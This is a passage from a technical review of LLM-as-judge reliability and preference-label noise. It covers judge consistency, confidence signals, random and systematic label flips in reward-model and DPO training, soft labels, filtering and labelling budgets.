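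With chance agreement of a third, Gemini's kappa means it matched about 67% of all the labels. That would happen if, for example, people had called a fifth of the pairs ties and Gemini had matched almost none of those. The gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, which the researchers call "kappa deflation", is then mostly due to their counting different pairs for the two measures.

### Consistency on close and distant pairs

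A judge's average consistency over all pairs may hide which inconsistencies matter. Brocai and Becker tested this in their study of school texts and student essays. They built a Bradley-Terry ranking from each judge's verdicts on each collection, then measured accuracy by how closely it matched a ranking based on human ratings.

Six judges and two collections give 12 combinations. Across these, the correlations with ranking accuracy were:

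| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap consistency, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Swap consistency, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 |
| Swap consistency, most distant quarter of pairs | 0.90 |
| Share of groups of three that violate transitivity | −0.61 |

Only the correlation for distant pairs was statistically significant. This fits Brocai and Becker's argument that reversed verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, because comparisons with other texts will still place both texts roughly where they belong. But a judge that prefers one of the hardest texts to one of the easiest moves both far from their correct positions.

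They also simulated judges that each agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs but made their errors on different pairs. The rankings got worse as more of the errors fell on pairs that were far apart in quality. A judge that recognises large differences in quality and picks the longer text when two are close can therefore produce a better ranking than one that judges close pairs well but misses large differences.

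Gemma 3 4B was the least consistent of the real judges. On the school texts, it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, and on 9% of the closest quarter of pairs. Its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69, although GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs.

Brocai and Becker conclude that overall consistency is too weak a signal for choosing a judge, but 12 data points are too few to support that conclusion or to rule out a moderate or even strong overall relation. The correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.86, and the points aren't independent because each judge appears twice. The correlation is about 0.37 for the school texts alone and 0.83 for the essays alone.

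The contrast between close and distant pairs is more robust. Gemma 3 4B was by far the least consistent judge and produced the worst ranking of both collections, so its results could have produced the correlations almost by themselves. Without it, the overall correlation falls to about 0.25, but the correlation for distant pairs is still about 0.86.

To measure consistency on distant pairs, a developer needs human ratings to identify those pairs, and could use the same ratings to measure accuracy directly. Without human ratings, a developer can instead compare answers from models of very different ability, as Sage does in its easy set. Feng and colleagues used that set for their comparison with LLMBar. Because the set's pairs are mostly far apart in quality, their strong correlation is compatible with the weaker overall correlation that Brocai and Becker found.

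There is less evidence about human raters. In the small studies of mental arithmetic and golf described earlier, people with a higher ratio of discrimination to inconsistency also tended to be more accurate. But that ratio rises when people are better at telling items apart as well as when they are more consistent, so the result doesn't show whether consistency alone is linked to accuracy.

### When a model repeats its answer

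The second question is whether the labels a judge gives consistently are more accurate than its other labels. Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions, not judging pairs. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Participants put each question to a model 50 times at a temperature of 1. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the others came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

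Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one (one minus the minority share). Agreement helped predict whether the most common answer was right in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but never very well, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

Ding called agreement high when at least 80% of the answers matched. The last column of this GPQA table can be calculated from the other three.

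| Model | Majority answer right | Questions with high agreement | Wrong when agreement was high | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

The largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed with itself most often but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. When GPT-4.1's self-agreement was high, 48% of its answers were wrong, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%. High self-agreement was a much better sign that an answer was correct for GPT-4.1 mini.

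GPT-4.1, which Ding calls a frontier model, dates from April 2025, and newer models have long overtaken it. A smaller test of three Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions and ten answers per question, produced a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

The error rates may be overstated. Ding acknowledges that some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, and a good model would repeatedly be marked wrong on these. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, not much better than guessing. Ding attributes the drop to a preference for certain positions. Models do have such preferences, but a mistake in matching the shuffled options to the answer key would cause the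 same drop.

Agreement predicted accuracy better on AIME, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, than on GPQA, where they were 0.20 to 0.38. One likely reason is that AIME questions have many more possible answers, so a model that doesn't know the right one tends to give different wrong answers. GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers coincide more often. A judge comparing two answers has only two possible verdicts, or three with ties, so its wrong verdicts on a pair will usually all be the same. Agreement may therefore be an even weaker guide to accuracy for preference labels.

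How far to trust high consistency also depends on how hard the questions are. In Zhang and colleagues' test on financial exams, about 6% of highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. Both studies set the threshold for high consistency at 0.8 but calculated consistency differently. Discarding the less consistent answers in the financial test would have kept about 90% of answers and lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Zhang and colleagues' headline finding, that 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent, is less worrying than it sounds because about 90% of all answers were highly consistent too.

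Some results make agreement look like a worse sign of accuracy than it is because of how they define an error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes earlier work on questions where a model gave the same wrong answer in all fifteen attempts. A detector based on disagreement between attempts scored these errors as riskier than correct answers only 46% of the time, compared with 88% for errors on which the attempts varied. The first figure could hardly have been above 50%, because the researchers had selected errors with no disagreement and no correct answer could show less. The result shows that such errors exist and that a disagreement-based detector can't find them, but its importance depends on how common they are.

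### Repeated verdicts on preference pairs

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ran the same kind of test on preference pairs from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between chatbots. Two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, each gave five verdicts per pair at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers measured confidence as the share of the five verdicts that matched the majority, then calculated the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

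In five of the six tests, the AUROC was 0.5 or lower. For the 7B model on MT-Bench it was 0.41, which would mean that unanimous verdicts were wrong more often than split ones. Taken at face value, these results mean that repeating the question does not help identify which preference labels to trust.

There is good reason to doubt this result. In the main experiments, the judges replied with only a verdict, and the researchers read its probability directly. For the 7B model, that probability predicted accuracy with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 on the same three benchmarks. If the five repeated verdicts had come from the same prompt, their vote share would have roughly estimated that probability. It would have predicted accuracy less well than the probability itself, but it shouldn't have done worse than chance.

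The 7B model's accuracy on MT-Bench also rose more than voting can explain, from about 73% to 84%, nearly the level that Norman and colleagues found for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With one-word replies, the majority of many sampled verdicts is the verdict the judge gives at temperature zero, so voting can't improve accuracy much. The repeated runs probably used a different prompt or a different way of counting correct verdicts.

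*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that reason before giving a verdict. On JudgeBench, semantic entropy, which is usually based on how much a model's sampled outputs differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 across seven judges. The paper lists semantic entropy among methods that need only one run, so it may have used a simplified version. The relation is weak, but it is positive for every judge and more plausible than the one in *SCOPE*.

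The researchers also tested whether vote shares could serve as probabilities, so that a verdict a judge gives in nine runs out of ten would be right 90% of the time. Each judge labelled each pair ten times, and the researchers averaged the gap between vote share and accuracy. On pairs with human preference labels, the average gap ranged from 7 percentage points for a prompted Qwen 32B judge to 32 points for Llama Scout.

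J1 Llama 8B, a model trained for judging, had a gap of 31 points and was right on about 60% of these pairs. If its vote shares were too high throughout, as they generally were for Llama judges on JudgeBench, it gave its most common verdict in about 91% of its votes on average. Many of these pairs may be matters of taste, but a developer who read 91% as the chance of matching the human label would be badly misled.

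For the Qwen judges on JudgeBench, vote shares were too low relative to accuracy instead of too high, but this may not reflect real inconsistency. On mathematics problems, the prompted Qwen 32B judge was right in about 96% of single runs, yet the gap between its vote share and accuracy was 29 points, so its vote shares must have averaged roughly 67%. With two possible verdicts, the average should have been at least about 96%, because single runs can't be right more often than they match the majority. The Qwen judges scored both answers and the higher score won, so equal scores or unreadable replies may have reduced the vote shares.

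Miscalibration is less serious than failure to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. If a judge is right on 70% of its unanimous verdicts and 50% of its split ones, its vote shares are far too high as estimates of its accuracy, but a developer can still use them to decide which labels to check first. With some reference labels, the developer can also work out how often verdicts at each level of agreement are right.

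### Accepting only confident labels

A developer may be able to identify trustworthy labels without repeated runs. Swapping the order of the answers takes one extra run, and reading the verdict's probability takes none. Badshah and colleagues compared these signals on several judges, including Skywork-Critic, a small model trained to compare answers. The table shows the AUROC for each. The last column uses an answer's probability of winning, averaged over the two orders.

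| Judge and pairs | Verdict probability, one order | Same winner in both orders | Probability averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, JudgeBench | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, safety pairs | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Skywork-Critic, MT-Bench | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Skywork-Critic, Chatbot Arena | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Skywork-Critic, RewardBench | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

All three signals separate right verdicts from wrong ones better than chance, and the differences between them are small. The first column covers a slightly different set of verdicts from the other two, so small gaps mean little. Performance depends much more on the material being judged than on the choice of signal. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct, even the best signal is only slightly informative.

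A developer can accept only labels above a confidence threshold. *SCOPE* sets this threshold using a sample of pairs that have reference labels. It looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted labels below a chosen limit, with a small safety margin for the size of the sample. Badshah and colleagues prove that the expected error rate stays within the limit if new pairs resemble the sample.

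With the limit set at 10%, Skywork-Critic could keep 99.6% of its labels on RewardBench but only 38% on MT-Bench. Qwen2.5 7B could keep just 2% on JudgeBench. An earlier method, *Trust or Escalate* (2024), gives the same kind of guarantee. When Badshah and colleagues ran it on MT-Bench with votes from five simulated annotators as the confidence signal, it accepted 17% to 23% of labels, compared with 25% to 54% for *SCOPE*. Five votes can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so in practice the method could accept few labels that weren't unanimous.

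The rejected pairs can go to a better judge. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each verdict and writes no text. They accepted JEV's label when its confidence was high and otherwise used GPT-6, which cost 277 times as much per judgement. On 1,610 preference pairs, the combination sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

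JEV's confidence also identified most of the verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. Reversing the order changed 95 of its 1,850 verdicts, and only three of those 95 had a confidence of 0.9 or more. On preference pairs, JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 12% to 21% of its errors. For GPT-6, which had to state its confidence as a number, the share was 25% to 41%.

Probabilities aren't always this informative. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared the probability of a judge's verdict with how often each answer was actually better, using 490 pairs. When the probabilities gave answer A an average 3% chance of winning, A won 31% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability worked better, with an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the verdict's probability. The paper suggests that the verdict's probability reflects the judge's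 confidence after it has already settled on an answer, much as it does when a judge writes an explanation first.

Neither study shows that one method is best for every judge, so a developer needs some labelled pairs, though perhaps only a modest number, to find out which signal works. Li and colleagues found that choosing the threshold cautiously with about 100 labelled pairs cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. On two harder sets of pairs, where JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, this procedure sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy exactly.

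Confidence was least useful where the judge made systematic errors. Li and colleagues tested JEV on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.76 on those pairs, compared with 0.84 when the answers were similar in style. On longer prose without reference material, every language-model judge they tested had close to chance accuracy but was still confident.

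## What changeable labels do to preference data

A reward model learns from the labels its developer keeps, including those that the same rater or AI judge would change if asked again. Random changes weaken the preferences in the data without reversing them. Collecting more labels can make up for that loss, but not for systematic errors, which the reward model learns as if they were preferences.

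### How random flips dilute a preference

Suppose careful labellers would pick answer A over answer B with probability p, but a random share e of their labels comes out reversed. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the labeller preferred A and the label survived, which has probability p(1 − e), or the labeller preferred B and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives

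P(label favours A) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

A's lead over an even split is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that flip. If 20% of labels flip, a 73% preference for A looks like 64%. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. On a pair where people split 55 to 45, the lead equals two standard errors after about 400 labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, the split becomes 53 to 47, and reaching the same certainty takes about 1,100 labels. For close pairs, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels flipped. If a pair has a correct verdict and the only errors are random flips, (1 − 2e)² equals 2S − 1, where S is self-agreement, so a retest is enough to estimate how many more labels the flips make necessary.

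| Labels flipped (e) | Lead shrinks to | Self-agreement if one answer is clearly better | Labels needed on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 58% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 52% | 25 times |

The chatbot users repeated 68% of their verdicts after three days, which would put them in the 20% row if every change were a slip on a pair with a clear winner. Some changes probably came from indecision, which would make the users' true slip rate lower.

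Flips also shrink the gaps between scores. With 20% of labels flipped, a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 becomes about 0.57 and a gap of 3 becomes about 1.22. No gap can exceed 1.39, because even an answer that everyone prefers gets only 80% of the labels. But the order of the answers stays the same, so a developer can still pick the best of several.

A reward model can also pool labels across pairs. If thousands of pairs compare a clear explanation with a muddled one, the label flips largely cancel out, even with one label per pair.

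Pooling labels doesn't help when the errors share a cause. If a labeller always favours the longer answer, every further label repeats the bias, and the reward model can't separate length from quality.

### Experiments that flip labels at random

Researchers test these effects by corrupting some labels before training. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a finding by Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) that random flips seem to do little harm to reward models until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. Newer experiments show a similar pattern, but also damage that average accuracy can hide.

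In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on labels with seven levels, from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. They replaced some labels with a random level, then tested the model on RewardBench. A random label is as likely to favour one answer as the other, so replacing half the labels dilutes preferences as much as flipping a quarter of them.

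| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench average | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 94.1% | 72.8% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 89.4% | 63.6% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| All | 50% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 44.1% |

With three-quarters of its labels random, the model still got 87% of the ordinary chat pairs right, but it did little better than chance on the hard ones. The formula predicts this, because diluting a lead matters most where the lead was already small. Differences of a few points mean little, however, since the score on reasoning questions rose from 62% to 72% even as the share of random labels went from half to three-quarters.

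In a second test, the researchers moved labels one level up or down. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, slightly higher than with clean labels. They conclude that their method resists systematic noise. But each label moved up or down at random, so the errors could average out, and a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. A harder test would use a rater who always overstates how much better the longer answer is.

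Wu flipped labels in a set of 160,800 pairs that Anthropic had collected, then trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped and fell to chance with half flipped.

Those accuracy figures probably understate the harm because the original labels were already noisy. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's raters on only about 63% of pairs. If all the disagreement came from random errors, and both groups made them at the same rate, about a quarter of the labels were wrong before Wu changed any. The test labels would be equally noisy, so a measured drop of 0.9 points would correspond to a drop of about 1.8 points against correct labels. This correction is rough because much of the disagreement was presumably difference of opinion,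 but most of the baselines described as "clean" in these experiments contain noisy labels too.

A more sensitive measure is how often the noisy model ranks two answers differently from the model trained on the original labels. That happened on 11% of test pairs with 10% of labels flipped, 20% with 30% flipped and 44% with 50% flipped. Accuracy changed little with 10% of labels flipped because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5% went from wrong to right.

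Wu puts more weight on the reward margin, which is the average score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The margin halved once 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. But a margin can shrink this much without changing which answer scores higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, flipping 16% of labels reduces a gap of 3 to about 1.4.

Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and the smaller model then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model. The figure was 23% when Wu instead reversed the 30% with the largest margins. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do the most damage. This is surprising, because reversed labels on close pairs should do the least harm to a Bradley-Terry fit. The test also doesn't represent ordinary wavering, because a rater who can't decide between two close answers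 reverses about half of such labels, and Wu reversed all of them.

### Does the trained chatbot get worse?

Reward models are used to improve chatbots, so the quality of the chatbot's answers matters more than the reward model's accuracy. Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the clean reward model. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less this selection improved the answers. With 50% flipped, it was no better than picking at random. This is expected, because the factor 1 − 2e is then zero and the labels contain no information.

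Every reward model, even the one trained on pure noise, gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Wu calls this an illusion of progress. Any scoring rule would produce this rise, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A rise in the reward model's own scores therefore isn't evidence of better answers.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, measured how flipped labels affect a trained chatbot. They used SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Before training, Mistral 7B had a win rate of 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. Training on the original labels raised this to 32.1%, while training with 20% of the labels flipped raised it to 25.1%. The flips removed nearly half the benefit of training. Three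 other runs on the original labels averaged 31.4%, so chance variation between runs is too small to explain the difference.

Together with Wu's results, this suggests that a developer who checks only accuracy on held-out pairs could miss a substantial loss in chatbot quality. However, the two experiments used different models and data, and no published comparison seems to measure how the same flipped labels affect both reward-model accuracy and chatbot quality.

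### Errors that share a direction

Cho and colleagues also compared random and systematic errors. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO and measured how often it favoured the preferred answer in test pairs. They flipped labels at random in one condition and chose which labels to flip by answer length in the other, so that the errors in the second condition trained the model to prefer shorter answers.

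| Flipped labels | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% |
| 10%, chosen by length | 51.7% |

The length-based flips introduced a quarter as many errors but reduced accuracy almost twice as much. They lowered it by more than one percentage point for each 1% of labels reversed, presumably because the model applied the rule it had learned to pairs whose labels had not been changed.

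Methods that cope with random flips may fail on errors like these. Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO once the rate of length-based flips reached 20%. Cho and colleagues' method performed better. It gives less weight to pairs whose preference would weaken most after a small change to the model, and these pairs tended to include the length-based errors.

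Random flips alone can make a reward model's biases worse. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. This may be because length is easy to learn even from noisy labels, while subtler signs of quality need more data. If so, more labels would help, although they couldn't fix a bias in the labels themselves.

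Systematic errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

### What a 55-to-45 split contains

Some of the variation in labels reflects the strength of a preference rather than error. Bradley-Terry training estimates how much better one answer is from how often it wins. If a judge picks A in 55 runs out of 100, the score gap is 0.20, and if it picks A in 95 runs, the gap is 2.94. At temperature zero the judge picks A every time in both cases, so the labels no longer show which preference was weak.

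Because B has no wins to limit the gap, training keeps pushing the two scores apart until fitting other pairs prevents it or training ends. The reward model may end up as confident about a pair where the judge barely preferred A as about one where A was plainly better.

A judge that samples at a temperature of 1 repeats its verdict on the 55-to-45 pair only 50.5% of the time, but its labels are more informative for this purpose. Each label adds its own penalty, so 55 labels for A and 45 for B have the same average effect on training as a record of the exact split. The same is true when many similar pairs each get a single sampled label, but there is more noise.

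Whether to keep the split depends on its cause. The judge's labels may vary because the pair is a close call that most readers would recognise as one, or because the judge is unreliable on a pair that people find easy. If the developer wants only the judge's usual verdict, running it at temperature zero takes little compute.

Taking the majority verdict of several raters discards the split in the same way. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on raters' scores combined into one label per example. The model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on the better answer, and by 1.34 where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to write in one style almost as firmly as it learns to avoid bad answers.

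Keeping every rater's label made the models less confident, but they still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones well. A version that gave each answer a range of scores instead of a single number raised the AUROC for identifying disputed pairs by 0.16.

### Training on soft labels

A soft label records the split itself. If a judge picks the long necklace answer in seven runs out of ten, the label is 0.7 instead of a win. With q as the soft label and P as the probability that the current scores give to the same answer, the penalty is

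−q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P),

which is smallest when P equals q. A label of 0.7 therefore pulls the score gap towards 0.85. This is the same as training on all ten verdicts separately and dividing by ten. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since a judge that really picks the long answer half the time will do so at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time. But such errors are random, and they shrink as the model learns from more pairs.

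Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, used soft labels to train groups of reward models, aiming to make the share of models that score an answer higher match the share of people who prefer it. They train the first model on the soft labels and each later model on the differences that remain. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to match the labels more closely than the best possible single model.

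The single model in that comparison had to pick a winner, so if 70% of people preferred A, it would count as predicting 100%. A Bradley-Terry model can match the 70% with a score gap of 0.85. The comparison therefore shows that all-or-nothing predictions are poor, but not that several models are better than one trained on soft labels (the share of people who prefer each answer). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains one model on soft labels and has it estimate a variance as well as a score.

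These shares mostly come from different people, so they combine differences of taste with individual wavering. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, come closer to the repeated verdicts of a single judge. They obtain a soft label q by averaging a judge's repeated verdicts or by reading its token probabilities. Their method treats q as uncertain and allows the true preference to lie anywhere in the range

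q ± √(ρq(1 − q)),

where the developer chooses ρ. With ρ = 0.04, a label of 0.5 allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6, while a label of 0.95 allows about 0.91 to 0.99. For each pair, training uses whichever end of the range contradicts the model's current preference more. The model therefore pays a larger penalty for confidence on a pair where the judge wavered.

Kim and colleagues report that this method was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO, both on UltraFeedback and in a simulation of choosing which women to phone in a maternal health programme. The method adds a margin of caution to the soft labels, so the improvement can't be credited to soft labels alone.

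Label smoothing imitates soft labels without extra verdicts by moving every label the same distance towards an even split, say from 100% to 90%. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), smoothing represents ambiguous items better only by making the model less certain about clear ones. Labels from real people avoid that trade-off because they show which items are ambiguous. The paper's experiments used between 3 and 100 people per item. A model needed more people per item to learn which items caused the most disagreement than to match the average split.

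Another simple option is to train on majority verdicts and adjust the model's confidence afterwards. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), five people rated the severity of bullying in each online comment. The paper scored models by the squared difference between predicted and actual rating shares, so lower is better. An adjustment that used only majority labels improved the score from 0.294 to 0.182, closing about half the gap, and a more flexible one reached 0.164. Much of the apparent benefit of soft labels may therefore come from correcting general overconfidence. However, a simple adjustment can't identify a pair on which raters split 55 to 45 unless the model already gives the two answers similar scores.

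The meaning of a soft label depends on the question. If 60% of people prefer the short necklace answer, a model of taste should learn 0.6. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that when one answer is correct, 0.6 is a sound label only if vote shares match accuracy. The earlier tests showed that judges' vote shares often don't.

### Filtering out inconsistent labels

Many developers do the opposite of recording the split and keep only the pairs on which a labeller is consistent. Suppose a judge picks A with probability p each time, and the developer runs it twice and keeps the pair if the verdicts match. Among the pairs that survive, A's share of wins is

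p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Keeping only the pairs that a judge labels the same way twice turns an 80% preference into 94% and a 55% preference into 60%. This filtering squares the odds, so every Bradley-Terry gap doubles, exactly as it would if the developer halved the judge's temperature. It also removes half of the most evenly balanced pairs but only about a third of the 80-to-20 ones. The remaining labels contain fewer random errors, but they exaggerate preferences, under-represent close calls, and still include every error that the judge repeats.

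*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes training a tiny model to sound more like natural speech. The researchers had a judge label 382 pairs of answers twice and kept the 307 pairs on which both verdicts matched. An early version trained on 89 pairs won 18 of 24 blind comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. A small number of consistent labels can evidently improve a model considerably, but the result doesn't show that adding the 75 discarded pairs would have made the model worse.

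Older evidence suggests that a mixture of close and clear pairs is better. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) started from pairs of summaries that several people had compared. On one pair, 22 people split 11 to 11, and on another all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each and trained a reward model on each set. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a range of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random.

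The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced by far the worst. Gooding and Mansoor argue that the summaries in unanimous pairs often differ in obvious ways, and that the model learns little from them about finer distinctions. The low-agreement set's poor result is also unsurprising, because picking a single winner from an 11-to-11 pair is arbitrary. A soft label of 0.5 would at least have recorded that the summaries were equally good.

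The mixed set had an advantage unrelated to its value for training, because the test pairs were a random sample and so also had a range of agreement levels. The high-agreement model did better on some qualities, including factual consistency, where its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with expert ratings, compared with 0.22 for the mixed set. The mixed set did better on relevance (0.69 against 0.46) and coherence. A developer who cares mainly about factual errors might reasonably prefer the high-agreement pairs. The study selected pairs by agreement between people, so it doesn't directly test filtering by self-agreement.

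*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) seems to point the other way. In simulations, noisier labels produced reward models that made worse choices, and the paper suggests that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But comparing a clean dataset with a noisy one doesn't show what happens when a developer discards part of a dataset. Filtering also leaves fewer pairs, an effect Gooding and Mansoor controlled for by making all their sets the same size.

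Filtering can also remove raters instead of pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the least consistent raters from the PluriHarms harm scores reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They present this as evidence that inconsistency has serious consequences. The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better.

The more consistent raters also gave higher harm scores (the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65), perhaps partly because of how the researchers measured consistency. Dropping the inconsistent raters therefore left a stricter group. If the lenient raters were careless, the filter corrected an error, but if they held different views from the strict raters, it changed whose views count. Either explanation would account for reversed majorities, and PluriHarms has no reference answers to test which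 is right.

Removing raters at random would also reverse some close majorities, so the reversal rate from removing inconsistent raters should be compared with the rate from random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves reward models. They also found that raters' background and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting people with particular traits.

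Asking raters to justify their labels doesn't identify the unreliable ones either. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected but labelled it as their choice. They noticed the switch only 9% of the time, and often went on to explain what was good about the rejected answer. That answer appeared alone, which made the switch harder to spot, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence that a rater would choose the same answer again.

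### More pairs, more raters or more repeats

With a fixed budget, a developer can label new pairs, ask more raters about the same pairs, or ask the same raters again. The choice depends on what the labels are for. Take the simple aim of estimating how often people prefer a new chatbot to an old one. With N pairs, K raters per pair and R labels per rater, the variance of the estimate is

V_pairs/N + V_raters/(NK) + V_repeats/(NKR),

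where the three V terms are the variance between pairs, between raters on the same pair, and between one rater's repeated verdicts. New pairs reduce all three terms, new raters reduce two, and repeats reduce only the last. Suppose the variances are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, and the developer can afford 1,000 labels.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, one label each | 1.6 points |
| 200 pairs, five raters each | 2.5 points |
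| 200 pairs, one rater five times each | 2.9 points |

Labelling new pairs is better than relabelling old ones, even though 40% of the variance comes from raters changing their minds, because new pairs average out that inconsistency just as well as repeats do. New pairs also expose a reward model to a wider variety of answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, labelling new items is better than relabelling if the budget is large enough.

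More raters per item are worthwhile when the aim is to learn how opinions are divided. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe simulations at Google that tested budgets of up to 50,000 labels and up to 500 raters per item. They conclude that benchmarks based on majority verdicts should generally use more items, while those that measure the spread of opinion often need more than 10 raters per item rather than the usual one to five. They also find that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the balance between items and raters is right.

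The simulator that Pandita and Homan (2026) describe in *Thesis Proposal* compares a model that matches human opinion perfectly with one whose answers are partly noise, and checks whether the benchmark can distinguish them. The table shows the smallest budget that was enough to distinguish them at 30% noise, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Material | Majority verdict | Spread of opinion |
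|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater | 1,000 labels, 120 raters |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 labels, 1 rater | 250 labels, 40 raters |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 labels, 100 raters | 250 labels, 240 raters |

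The columns differ clearly except in the last row. But with 120 raters per item, 1,000 labels cover only about eight comments, which is too few to judge a model on. A model that is 30% noise is easy to tell from a perfect one, so real comparisons between similar models would need more labels.

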